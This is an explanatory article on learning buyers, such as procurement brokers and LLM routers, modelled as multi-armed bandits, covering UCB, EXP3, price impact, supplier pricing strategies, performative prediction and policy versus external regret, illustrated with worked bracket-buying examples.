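# Learning to buy from suppliers that adapt their prices to the buyer

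## Repeated buying as a bandit problem

A learning buyer is a computer program that repeatedly buys the same kind of good or service from a few competing suppliers and uses the results of earlier purchases to decide where to place the next order. Computer scientists usually model this task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the chooser repeatedly picks among options with unknown returns and sees only the return of the option it picks. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler in front of a row of machines wants the one that pays best, and can find it only by playing. Unlike slot machines, suppliers set their own prices and may look at the buyer's past orders before they do. Two fields bear on how much this matters: online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions with feedback in between, and the economics of pricing and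 contracts.

In the basic version there are $K$ suppliers and $T$ rounds. In each round the buyer needs one unit and picks one supplier. The surplus is the unit's value to the buyer (the most the buyer could pay and be no worse off) minus the supplier's price. The surplus that supplier $i$ would deliver in round $t$ is $u_{i,t}$, and the supplier the buyer picks is $I_t$. The buyer collects $u_{I_t,t}$ and learns nothing about the surplus the other $K-1$ suppliers would have delivered in that round.

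In an invented example, a broker sources a metal bracket for manufacturers. A sound bracket is worth 10 dollars. Counting rejects and late deliveries, supplier A's brackets cost 6 dollars on average, B's cost 7 and C's cost 8, so the average surpluses are 4, 3 and 2 dollars. The broker does not know these averages at first and learns them one noisy order at a time. Procurement is a standard application of bandit algorithms, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists it alongside medical trials and ad placement.

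The second case is a router, a program that receives users' queries and sends each one to one of several language models, often from competing companies. The return is the quality of the answer weighed against its cost. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) points out that a deployed router observes accuracy and cost only for the model it calls, while prices and quality change over time. The choice of model matters because no model is best at everything. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) reports that no model dominates the others more than a third of the time, though its tests use old models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the exact share has probably changed. A router receives the query before it chooses a model, which makes its task a contextual bandit problem. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) defines the goal as finding a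 rule that maps each query to a model and maximizes the expected sum of returns over all $T$ queries.

How much the buyer sees varies in practice. If suppliers post their prices, the broker can read all three before ordering and is uncertain only about quality. Routers can also get extra information. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) uses data from earlier offline tests to estimate how the models that the router did not call would have performed. The plain bandit model leaves out all such extra information.

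Without it, the buyer has to divide its orders between exploration (buying from a supplier to learn about it) and exploitation (buying from whichever supplier looks best so far). A broker that never tries A will never discover that A is cheapest, but every order it places with C to learn costs 2 dollars of surplus.

### Stochastic and adversarial versions

Bandit theory has two main models of how the numbers $u_{i,t}$ are generated. In a stochastic bandit, each supplier has a fixed probability distribution, unknown to the buyer, and every purchase from that supplier yields an independent draw from it. The broker's example fits this model if A's average stays at 4 dollars permanently.

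In an adversarial bandit, the surpluses can be any numbers within a fixed range, in any order, and need not be drawn from distributions. It is as if an opponent had picked them to make the buyer do badly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a rigged casino in which the owner sets the payout of every machine at every moment. An oblivious adversary sets all the payouts without regard to what the gambler does. An adaptive (or non-oblivious) adversary sets the next payouts based on the gambler's earlier choices.

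### External regret

To judge a buyer, the theory compares its total surplus with that of the best single supplier. The shortfall is the external regret:

$$R_T \;=\; \max_{i=1,\dots,K}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_{i,t}\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_{I_t,t}.$$

The first term is the largest total surplus from any single supplier over all $T$ rounds, including the rounds in which the buyer went elsewhere. The second term is the surplus the buyer actually collected. "External" distinguishes this regret from other kinds, such as policy regret, which evaluates an alternative plan using the prices that plan would have led to.

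Regret is easier to calculate in the stochastic version. The gap $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the best supplier's average surplus and supplier $i$'s, so each order to supplier $i$ adds $\Delta_i$ to the regret on average. A broker that places 800 of 1,000 orders with A and 100 each with B and C gives up 100 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 300 dollars of the 4,000 it would have made with A alone. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this quantity pseudo-regret, because it compares the buyer with the supplier that is best on average rather than the one that happened to do best. Most of the theorems concern this slightly weaker quantity.

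The most important question is how regret grows with $T$. If it grows in proportion to $T$, the buyer keeps losing the same amount per order. If it grows more slowly, regret per round goes to zero, and the program is a low-regret buyer. In the stochastic version, even simple methods achieve this. A buyer can try every supplier equally often for a trial period and then stay with the one that looks best. Slivkins shows that regret then grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ if the length of the trial period is well chosen. Better methods use the results so far to decide how much more to explore each supplier.

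### UCB

The best-known method of this kind for stochastic bandits is UCB ("upper confidence bound"). The theorems assume surpluses between 0 and 1, so we divide the broker's dollar surpluses by 10, which gives averages of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

1. Buy once from each supplier.
2. In every later round $t$, give each supplier a score: its average surplus so far plus a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$, where $n_i$ is the number of purchases from it to date.
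3. Buy from the supplier with the highest score and update its average.

A high score can mean that the supplier has done well or that the buyer has hardly tried it, and as Slivkins notes, either is a good reason to buy. The bonus shrinks with each purchase, so the buyer soon has little reason to keep trying a poor supplier. If the broker's observed averages equal their true values, the three scores are all about 0.446 after 10,000 rounds, with about 8,800 orders gone to A, 870 to B and 300 to C. The cost of learning is then around 1,500 dollars out of a possible 40,000.

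The proven guarantee is looser. For this size of bonus, the bound of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi puts the pseudo-regret at no more than

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\left(\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i}+2\right),$$

which comes to about 11,100 dollars for the broker at 10,000 orders and 16,600 at a million. A hundred times as many orders raise the ceiling by only half, because the logarithm grows so slowly. The guarantee weakens when two suppliers are nearly equal, since $\Delta_i$ then sits close to zero in the denominator. But confusing two nearly equal suppliers is also cheap, and a second bound, of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, holds however small the gaps are. There is little room for improvement on either count. No rule can keep its regret below the order of $\sqrt{KT}$ on every stochastic problem, and logarithmic growth is the best that any consistently good rule can achieve on a fixed one.

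All of this assumes that the distributions are fixed. UCB is also deterministic, apart from how it breaks ties, so an opponent who knows the rule can predict its next pick and make that supplier a bad choice in that round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that any deterministic buyer can suffer regret of at least $T/2$ in this way.

### EXP3

EXP3 ("exponential weights for exploration and exploitation") avoids the problem by choosing at random. It uses losses, each equal to 1 minus the scaled surplus.

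1. Start with the same probability for every supplier.
2. Draw a supplier according to the current probabilities, buy from it and note the loss.
3. Divide the loss by the probability that this supplier had in the draw, and add the result to the supplier's running total $\tilde L_i$. Leave the other totals alone.
4. Set the new probabilities in proportion to $e^{-\eta \tilde L_i}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ controls how sharply the buyer reacts, and return to step 2.

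The division in step 3 corrects for the fact that the buyer sees only the loss from the supplier it selects. Suppose a supplier has a 10 percent chance of being selected and would cause a loss of 0.6. The buyer records a loss of 6 for it one time in ten and 0 the other nine times, which averages 0.6. The running totals are therefore right on average for every supplier, including those the buyer seldom selects.

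With a suitable $\eta$, the pseudo-regret of EXP3 is at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. For the broker, that bound is about 2,570 dollars over 10,000 orders (26 cents an order) and 25,700 dollars over a million (2.6 cents an order). The square root grows much faster than UCB's logarithm, but the bound holds without any assumptions about distributions, so prices can jump, trend or cycle. At 10,000 orders, EXP3's bound is still lower than UCB's. The rates describe only growth, and the constants in these proofs are quite loose. A buyer can also get both kinds of guarantee from a single algorithm. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, constructed one whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, in the worst case and grows only as a power of $\log T$ when the returns are stochastic.

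Both guarantees are relative, so a broker can have zero regret and still earn little. If every supplier charges 9.90 dollars for a bracket worth 10, the broker makes ten cents an order.

### States, equilibria and commitment

In a bandit problem, the buyer faces the same kind of choice in every round, whatever it did before. A Markov decision process is more general because actions can affect the state in which the next choice is made. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example with a machine that is either good or worn. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2 a period. Replacing it costs 0.5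 but brings back a good one, which earns 1 a period until it wears out. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to replace a worn machine, although the immediate reward is lower. Reinforcement learning methods find such policies by trying actions and observing the rewards and states that follow, without knowing the probabilities beforehand. A buyer can therefore learn in a model that includes the supplier's state, but it then has much more to learn.

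The usual tool for analyzing parties that each pursue their own ends is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose two suppliers can each make the bracket for 4 dollars, and the broker buys one unit from the cheaper, tossing a coin if they tie. It is an equilibrium for both to charge 4 dollars. If both charge 9, each expects to earn 2.50 but could earn 4.99 by dropping its price to 8.99, so this is not an equilibrium. In an approximate, or $\varepsilon$-Nash, equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own strategy. Both charging 4.10 qualifies with $\varepsilon$ at 5 cents, since each expects to earn 5 cents and would earn less than 10 cents by undercutting the other. In a game of $T$ rounds, researchers often let $\varepsilon$ grow with $T$, but more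 slowly, so that the possible gain per round approaches zero. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) use this version in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* for suppliers that sell to a learning buyer.

In a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game, the leader fixes a rule first, and the follower sees the rule and picks its best response. Commitment means keeping to the rule even when breaking it would earn more, and it can raise the leader's profit a lot. Rawat works out the case of a seller whose product costs nothing to make and lasts for years, with customers whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller that commits to a price of 0.5 for good earns 0.25. One that can reset its price in each of 200 periods earns 0.058 if both sides are patient (a discount factor of 0.99), because customers foresee the price cuts and wait for them. A buyer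 can also lead. Braverman and colleagues assume that the buyer fixes its purchasing rule before the first round and that the suppliers know it. A company that runs UCB or EXP3 unaltered for a year is in much the same position, even if it doesn't see its software as a commitment.

### What the bandit model assumes about suppliers

Applied to purchasing, the standard bandit model and its regret guarantees rest on three assumptions.

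1. Returns do not depend on past choices. For every supplier $i$ and round $t$, the surplus $u_{i,t}$ (or, in the stochastic version, its distribution) is the same whatever the buyer did in rounds 1 to $t-1$. Prices may change, even violently, as long as they would have changed in the same way had the buyer ordered elsewhere. Stochastic bandits and oblivious adversaries satisfy this condition; adaptive adversaries do not.
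2. Options have no goals. The numbers come from a distribution or a table, and the model contains no entry for what a supplier earns on a sale, so no supplier has a reason to prefer one price to another. This is true of the adversarial version too, where the opponent is a device for describing the worst case and has no costs or profits.
3. The best single option is a sensible yardstick. A buyer that had stayed with supplier $i$ throughout would have collected $\sum_t u_{i,t}$, the total that the regret formula credits to that supplier, and doing about as well as the best such buyer counts as success. For a router, the best fixed rule from queries to models takes the place of the best supplier.

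## How a purchase changes later prices

The assumption that returns do not depend on past choices fails whenever a supplier looks at the buyer's orders before setting its next price. A price response is a change in later prices caused by the buyer's own purchases or refusals, while drift is a change that would have happened whatever the buyer did. For example, a 30-cent increase in the price of a bracket is drift if every supplier adds it because steel has become more expensive, but it is a price response if supplier A adds it because the broker has just placed three orders in a row with A. The broker sees the same increase in both cases, but it could have avoided the price response by ordering elsewhere.

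Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, put both kinds of change into one formula for the price of a traded asset:

$$P_{t+1} = (P_t + \delta_t)\,\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the amount by which the trade in round $t$ changes the price, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is an outside shock that averages 1. Running the same shocks through the formula with every $\delta_t$ set to zero gives a second price path, and the difference between the two paths is the response. Suppose A charges 6 dollars, an order raises the price by 30 cents, and more expensive steel then adds 5 percent. The new price is 6.615 dollars. Without the order it would have been 6.30 dollars, so drift accounts for 30 cents of the increase and the response for 31.5 cents. A simulation can produce both paths, but a real buyer sees only the one that includes its own trades and has to estimate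 the other.

An adaptive adversary also reacts to purchases, but only to hurt the buyer. *A bandit model of bilateral trade with two-sided learning* (Watt and Aybas, 2021) contrasts it with a strategic seller, which wants to keep as much of the value as it can. An adversary might have A offer brackets at 1 dollar in exactly the rounds when the broker orders from B, to make B look like a bad choice. A real supplier gains nothing from a low price that nobody takes. If A can make a bracket for 5.50 dollars and B charges 7 for an equally good one, the broker can expect A's price to fall between the two. Suppliers are therefore easier to predict than an adversary, and when they compete for an order, their self-interest can help the buyer.

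### Rising costs and price impact

The simplest way a purchase changes later prices is by changing the supplier's costs. Suppose A has enough steel in stock for 1,000 brackets, and new steel will cost it 50 cents more per bracket. An order for 1,000 uses up the cheaper steel, and A's price rises from 6 dollars to 6.50 even if A knows nothing about the broker. Orders also raise A's price once its machines are full and it has to pay overtime. Costs can also fall with practice, so that a purchase makes later ones cheaper.

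The best measurements come from financial markets, where exchanges record every trade. Traders call the effect price impact. As Bouchaud (2009), in *Price Impact*, puts it, their second purchase costs more on average than their first because of their own impact. The classic model is that of Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. An insider knows what a share is really worth, other traders buy and sell at random, and competing market makers (dealers who set the price and take the other side of each trade) see only the total order $y$. A large buy order may well come from the insider, so the market makers set the price at

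$$p = p_0 + \lambda y, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u},$$

where $p_0$ is the price before the trade, $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the share's value and $\sigma_u$ that of the random orders. If $\sigma_v$ is 2 dollars and $\sigma_u$ is 1,000 shares, every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by a dollar. An insider who knows that the share is worth 2 dollars more than $p_0$ does best to buy 1,000 shares, for an expected profit of 1,000 dollars. Buying 2,000 would raise the price by the full 2 dollars and leave no profit at all.

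Kyle's market makers have no production costs. They raise the price because an order may imply that the share is worth more. A bracket maker could likewise take a rush of orders as a sign that brackets will soon be scarce.

Later work on executing large trades divides price impact into two parts. Temporary impact is the extra price for demanding a lot at once, and it disappears when the order is complete. Permanent impact is a lasting shift in the price. In *Optimal execution of portfolio transactions*, Almgren and Chriss look for trading schedules that keep both costs low without exposing the trader to too much price risk in the meantime. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) use a version in which a purchase of $x$ shares at price $P$ incurs a temporary cost of $\beta\sigma(x/V)xP$ and moves the later price by $\alpha\sigma(x/V)P$.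 Here $\sigma$ is the stock's daily volatility, $V$ is its average daily volume, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The temporary cost grows with the square of the order size, so splitting an order into two equal parts halves the total temporary cost. Splitting doesn't reduce the permanent part, because the first half of the order raises the price paid for the second.

Actual prices behave less neatly. In most data the impact of a large order grows with the square root of its size:

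$$I = Y\sigma\sqrt{Q/V},$$

where $Q$ is the size of the whole order and $Y$ is a constant between about 0.5 and 1. With $Y = 1$ and a daily volatility of 2 percent, an order for 1 percent of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2 percent. An order four times as large moves it by 0.4 percent, where Kyle's linear rule would predict 0.8. Using data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, *The "double" square-root law* (2025) finds the same pattern in the small trades into which traders split their large orders, and finds that the impact of each small trade then fades. There is no agreed explanation, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025). The exponent also varies. For large orders that other traders could see on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) estimates an exponent of about 0.32 instead of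 one half. Still, if impact fades, a buyer that can wait between orders will pay less.

A program trained in a market where its orders don't move prices will not learn to wait. Abbade and Costa trained trading agents on simulated markets in NASDAQ 100 stocks, once with a flat fee and once with price impact. Under the flat fee, one algorithm, TD3 with its default settings, traded 19 percent of its portfolio a day at an average cost of $200,000. With price impact, it traded 1 percent a day at a cost of $8,000. Other algorithms changed much less, and the ranking of the algorithms changed, so a test that leaves out price impact may also pick the wrong program.

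### What suppliers infer and learn

A supplier can also infer from a purchase what the buyer is willing to pay. If the broker accepts a price of 7 dollars at once, A can conclude that a bracket is worth at least that much to the broker and ask for 7.50 next time. *Dynamic Competition in the Era of Big Data* (Kehoe, Larsen and Pastorino, 2022) describes retailers that already tailor offers to individual purchase histories. It also cites an estimate, based on browsing histories and demographic data, that even simple personalized pricing can raise a seller's revenue by more than 12 percent. A buyer that expects its purchases to raise later prices has a reason to hold back from buying, which economists call the ratchet effect.

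A supplier can get a similar result without a model of the buyer by leaving pricing to a learning algorithm. Watt and Aybas simulated one seller with no costs and one buyer, to whom the good was worth 1.40 on average. The seller used UCB to choose among eight prices from 0.50 to 1.90, and the buyer used a version of UCB that takes the posted price into account. The seller ended up offering 1.30 in 56 percent of rounds, and the buyer accepted that price 99.7 percent of the time. The reported figures imply that the seller earned about 1.20 per round and the buyer about 0.11. The seller's algorithm relied only on the results of its earlier offers, so each time the buyer accepted 1.30, the seller became more likely to offer it again.

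The number of sellers had a large effect on prices. When Watt and Aybas had three sellers learn independently, each seller most often charged the lowest or second-lowest price on the list.

### Competition for the buyer's custom

Competing suppliers may even pay to have a buyer try their products. *Learning and Strategic Pricing* (Bergemann and Valimaki, 1996) starts from the bandit problem of a buyer who does not know how good each seller's product is. It lets the sellers set the prices, and assumes that the buyer and sellers all look ahead and see how each purchase turns out.

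In a simple example, two suppliers, A and B, can each make a bracket for 4 dollars, and a broker needs one bracket in each of two rounds. A's brackets are certain to be worth 8 dollars. B is new, and its brackets are worth either 10 or 5 dollars, with equal probability. The broker learns which after one purchase. B's brackets are worth less than A's on average, at 7.50 dollars, but trying B first creates larger average gains from trade over the two rounds. Buying from A twice creates gains of 4 + 4 = 8 dollars. Buying from B first and then from whichever supplier turns out better creates an average of 3.50 dollars in the first round and (6 + 4)/2 = 5 dollars in the second, for a total of 8.50 dollars.

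In the equilibrium that Bergemann and Valimaki single out, the supplier that makes the sale charges

$$p_i = c + (x_i - x_j),$$

where $c$ is the cost of production, $x_i$ is the current expected worth of its own product and $x_j$ that of its rival's. B therefore sells its first bracket for 4 + 7.50 − 8 = 3.50 dollars, 50 cents below cost. If it proves good, B charges 6 dollars in the second round and makes a profit of 2. If it proves bad, A sells for 7 and makes 3. A does not fight for the first order, because it stands to gain if B's brackets turn out to be bad.

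The experiment happens because the prices reflect future payoffs for the buyer and both suppliers. The losing supplier quotes a price at which it is indifferent between making the sale and losing it. The winner must offer the buyer at least as good a deal, counting both today's purchase and the buyer's later position. A supplier is willing to do this only if its sale creates the larger total value for all three parties, now and later. With two sellers and one product each, all equilibria of this kind are efficient.

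The buyer does not necessarily gain from efficiency. In each round, the pricing rule leaves the buyer with $x_j - c$, the gain from the product it did not buy. The table compares the totals over two rounds with those in a market where nobody can learn from a purchase and A sells both times at 4.50 dollars.

| | B tried first | Nothing to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| Supplier A | 1.50 | 1.00 |
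| Supplier B | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Total | 8.50 | 8.00 |

The broker pays nothing to try B, since the discount makes up for B's lower expected worth. It loses in the second round, when everyone knows which supplier is better and competition from the weaker one no longer keeps the price down. If both suppliers had kept to a fixed price of 4.50, as in an ordinary bandit problem, the broker would have borne the expected loss from trying B but ended up with 7.50 instead of 7. A broker that compares only the current round's offers ends up with less than in either of these cases. B can charge that broker 4.50 for the first bracket instead of 3.50, because the broker does not ask to be compensated for the weaker competition that follows.

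The efficiency result depends on having two sellers. Kehoe and colleagues construct an example with three in which the wrong seller gets the order. The third-best seller would gain if the buyer went to the second-best, and would be willing to pay the best seller to step aside, but it cannot do so through its own price. They also estimated a two-seller version of their model from eBay purchases of Apple and Samsung products between 2014 and 2017. In their simulation, individual pricing left a significant fraction of consumers better off than uniform pricing. People who liked the two brands about equally gained, while people who strongly preferred one brand lost. This fits the pricing rule, under which a buyer's surplus depends on how good its second choice is.

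Competition can also keep prices moving when buyers do nothing new. *Price Competition, Fluctuations and Welfare Guarantees* (Babaioff, Paes Leme and Sivan, 2015) gives an example with two sellers that hold two units each, and a buyer who values the first two units at 5 each, the third at 3 and the fourth at 1. If one seller charges 3, the other can sell both its units by charging slightly less, and the two undercut each other until the price reaches about 1.50. At that point a seller earns as much by returning to 3 and selling the buyer only a third unit, and the undercutting starts again. This cycle is drift, because the sellers already know the buyer's demand and are reacting to each other's prices.

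### Introductory offers and switching costs

Low prices followed by high ones are also typical of markets in which changing suppliers is expensive. The economists Paul Klemperer and Joseph Farrell developed much of the theory. Suppose A and B are equally good, each makes a bracket for 4 dollars, and the broker would have to spend 1.50 on new tooling to change supplier after the first round. In the second round, the supplier that won the first order can charge 5.50, because its rival cannot profitably sell for less than 4 and switching costs the broker another 1.50. Both suppliers know this in advance, so they bid the price of the first order down to 2.50. Over the two rounds, the broker pays 8 dollars, which is what the two brackets cost to make.

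The first-round discount covers the later markup only because the suppliers compete for new customers until they have given up all the extra profit they expect from it. If they compete less, the broker pays more in total. Either way, a program that learns from first-round prices will misjudge second-round prices. Low prices followed by higher ones do not prove that there are switching costs, though. In *Menu Pricing and Learning*, a firm with a new product starts with low prices to find out how well it suits the market, and raises them as it learns.

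Suppliers may also coordinate instead of competing. If A cuts its price from 9 dollars to 8 and B matches it within a week, A gains little, and both may learn to stay at 9. They can do this without talking to each other, because each can tell from the broker's orders when the other has undercut it.

### Stable and optimal decisions

In all of these channels, the buyer's decision changes the data the buyer later uses to judge it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general machine learning framework for such problems. Its first example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely. Formally, a decision $\theta$ produces data with the distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$. A decision is stable if no alternative would do better on the data that $\theta$ produces. It is optimal if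 no alternative would do better on the data that the alternative would produce.

The two can be far apart. Let the broker buy $q$ brackets a day, each worth 10 dollars, from a supplier whose price rises with the size of the order: $p(q) = 6 + q/100$. The stable and optimal orders are

$$q_S \in \arg\max_q\,\bigl(10 - p(q_S)\bigr)\,q, \qquad q_O = \arg\max_q\,\bigl(10 - p(q)\bigr)\,q.$$

The stable order is 400 brackets, which brings the price to 10 dollars. At that price no other quantity would earn more, and the broker's surplus is zero. The optimal order is 200, which brings the price to 8 dollars and earns 400 dollars a day. From the broker's records, a larger order looks better, since at 8 dollars every extra bracket seems to earn another 2 dollars. A program that orders a little more each day as long as brackets cost less than 10 dollars will therefore pass 200 and end up at 400. Kyle's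 insider avoids this mistake by buying 1,000 shares instead of 2,000.

The same factor of two appears when the learner is the seller. In a pricing example in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025), demand falls steadily as the price rises, and the stable price is exactly twice the optimal price. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) simulates a similar market. Repeatedly adjusting prices to the latest data leads to the stable prices, which bring in less revenue than the optimal prices. A method that also estimates how demand responds to price reaches the optimal prices.

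Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the response is mild enough. The condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the decision, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. They also show that with enough curvature the stable and optimal points lie close together. The bracket example has no curvature, because the surplus at a given price is proportional to the order. Even with curvature, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows by example that retraining can converge to the worst decision available.

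A buyer can check stability from its own records by asking whether another decision would have done better at the prices it saw. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that optimality is harder to check, because those records generally don't show the prices another decision would have led to. They divide any improvement into learning, which means doing better under current conditions, and steering, which means changing the conditions. When the broker goes from 400 brackets to 200, the whole gain of 400 dollars comes from steering the price down to 8 dollars. Learning contributes nothing, because every quantity earns zero at 10 dollars.

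The framework suits rising costs better than competition between suppliers. In its basic form, the same decision always leads to the same data, but suppliers remember earlier rounds. It also assumes that the data shift smoothly, but a supplier that has just lost an order by one cent may change its price sharply. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that models of strategic behavior start instead from what the other side wants.

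### Testing for a price response

A buyer cannot tell from its order history alone whether prices respond to its orders. If car production picks up, every broker orders more brackets and the price rises, so each broker will find that its own large orders came just before price increases. *Mechanical vs. informational components of price impact* describes the same problem in stock markets, where the measured impact of an order includes the effect of other people's orders that happen to coincide with it. A buyer's orders may also come before price increases because the buyer is good at forecasting. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) discusses whether trades move prices or predict changes that would have happened anyway.

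Bandit algorithms also make it harder to tell whether a purchase raised a supplier's price. They favor suppliers that look cheap, often because their prices are temporarily low. When such a price returns to normal after a purchase, the increase looks like a response to the purchase, even though it is ordinary drift.

Randomizing the orders removes these problems. Each week, the broker could toss a coin to decide whether to order 50 or 150 brackets from A, then compare the quotes A gives the week after small orders with those it gives the week after large ones. Suppose the quotes average 6.10 dollars after 25 small orders and 6.30 after 25 large ones. If individual quotes vary with a standard deviation of 30 cents, the standard error of the difference is about 8.5 cents, so chance would rarely produce a gap of 20 cents. Drift affects both groups equally on average. A buyer that runs EXP3 already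 chooses at random with known probabilities, so its records can serve as an experiment if the analysis weights each round to account for those probabilities.

A test that sets order sizes by coin toss can still underestimate how much large orders raise later quotes. If the effect of a large order lasts a month, it also raises the quotes that follow small orders. Keeping each order size for several weeks and ignoring the first few quotes after each change helps, but makes the test slower and more expensive. The supplier can also infer less from the test, because random orders reveal less about a buyer's needs than regular ones do. A supplier that notices the test may keep its prices low until it is over.

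The broker could also compare two accounts, buying heavily through one and rarely through the other, and request quotes on both at the same moment. Drift and rising costs affect both quotes, so a gap between them points to pricing based on the account's history. The test misses any response that reaches all customers, because that also affects both quotes. It fails if the supplier connects the accounts through a shared address or payment card, and a volume discount can hide a markup. Choosing at random which account to use for the heavy buying guards against existing differences between the accounts.

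Evidence from stock markets only partly applies to suppliers. *The short-term price impact of trades is universal* (2017) compared the trades of one firm, Capital Fund Management, with those of the rest of the market and found no significant difference in their short-term price impact. This would be expected on an anonymous exchange, where nobody knows who placed an order. But a bracket supplier usually knows who is ordering and can raise the price for that customer alone.

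## What regret measures when prices respond

External regret measures a buyer's performance at the prices that occurred, even if the buyer's own orders helped set them. It can therefore rank a bad purchasing rule above a good one, as a small example shows.

### An example with two suppliers

A buyer needs one item in every round, and the item is worth 10 dollars to it. Supplier B always charges 8. Supplier A's price rises by 1 dollar after each purchase from A and falls by 1 dollar after each round without one, but it never goes below 5 or above 10. The buyer sees both prices before it orders.

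Suppose A starts at 7 dollars and the buyer always takes the cheapest offer, choosing B in a tie. It buys from A at 7, which raises A's price to 8. The prices are now equal, so it buys from B, and A's price falls back to 7. The buyer keeps alternating between paying 7 and 8, for an average surplus of 2.50 dollars per round. Its external regret is zero, because regret is calculated from the recorded prices. A's are 7, 8, 7, 8 and so on, so always choosing A is counted as earning the same 2.50 per round, and always choosing B as earning 2.

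A more patient buyer orders from B twice at the start, which brings A's price down to 5. It then alternates between buying from A at 5 and buying from B while A is at 6. Its average surplus is (5 + 2)/2 = 3.50 dollars. Patience costs it 1 dollar in total over the first two rounds and gains it 1 dollar in every round after that.

No rule can average more than 3.50 per round in the long run. Each purchase from A below the 10-dollar ceiling raises A's price by a dollar, and only buying from B lowers it. Therefore, at most half the rounds can be profitable purchases from A, each earning at most 5.

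Yet the patient buyer has an external regret of 1 dollar per round. A's recorded prices are now 5, 6, 5, 6, so the formula assigns 4.50 dollars per round to a buyer that always chose A. No buyer could have earned that by always choosing A, because its orders would have pushed the price to 10 within five rounds, and it would have earned nothing afterwards.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the first term of the regret formula, which describes a buyer that secretly orders from one supplier while prices keep reacting to another buyer's orders. They also point out that an algorithm can get low regret by making the alternatives worse. If an order to one supplier caused all suppliers to charge 10 dollars in the next round, a buyer that always ordered from that supplier would earn almost nothing and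 have almost no regret, since the other offers would be just as bad.

Their alternative is policy regret. Let $u_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)$ be the surplus in round $t$ if the orders up to and including that round went to suppliers $i_1,\dots,i_t$. In this notation, external regret is

$$R_T=\max_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1},i)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(I_1,\dots,I_t),$$

and policy regret is

$$P_T=\max_{(j_1,\dots,j_T)\in\mathcal C}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(j_1,\dots,j_t)-\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)\right].$$

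Here $\mathcal C$ is the benchmark set of order sequences, usually just the $K$ sequences that stay with one supplier throughout. In the first formula, the benchmark replaces only the current order and keeps the buyer's history, while in the second it replaces the whole history, so the prices are those that the alternative plan would have produced. When prices do not depend on past orders, the two formulas differ only in the averaging over the buyer's random choices.

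The table shows both measures for four rules in the two-supplier example. All figures are long-run dollars per round, and the benchmark for policy regret is the best fixed supplier.

| Rule | Surplus | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest offer | 2.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| A only at 5 dollars | 3.50 | 1.00 | −1.50 |
| Always B | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Always A | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

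Policy regret ranks the rules correctly because it subtracts each rule's surplus from the same number, the 2 dollars that always buying from B would have brought. External regret uses a different benchmark for each rule. It even ranks the buyer that always uses B last, because A's price stays at a low 5 dollars as long as nobody buys from A.

### Why no rule works against every opponent

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no buyer can keep policy regret low against every opponent, even when the benchmark includes only policies that always buy from the same supplier. Their proof uses an opponent that permanently penalizes the buyer for its first move.

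1. The opponent knows the buyer's rule. It picks a supplier, say A, that the rule chooses in the first round with some probability $p$ above zero.
2. In the first round, both suppliers charge 5 dollars.
3. If the first order went to A, both suppliers charge 10 dollars in every later round. Otherwise both charge 5. Nothing the buyer does later makes any difference.
4. With probability $p$, the buyer therefore earns nothing after the first round.
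5. A buyer that had used B from the start would have earned 5 dollars in every round. The policy regret is at least $5p(T-1)$, which grows in proportion to $T$.

A buyer that tosses a coin for its first order loses an average of $2.50 per round in this way. Its external regret is zero because the two offers are identical in every round. The buyer discovers its mistake in the second round, too late to correct it.

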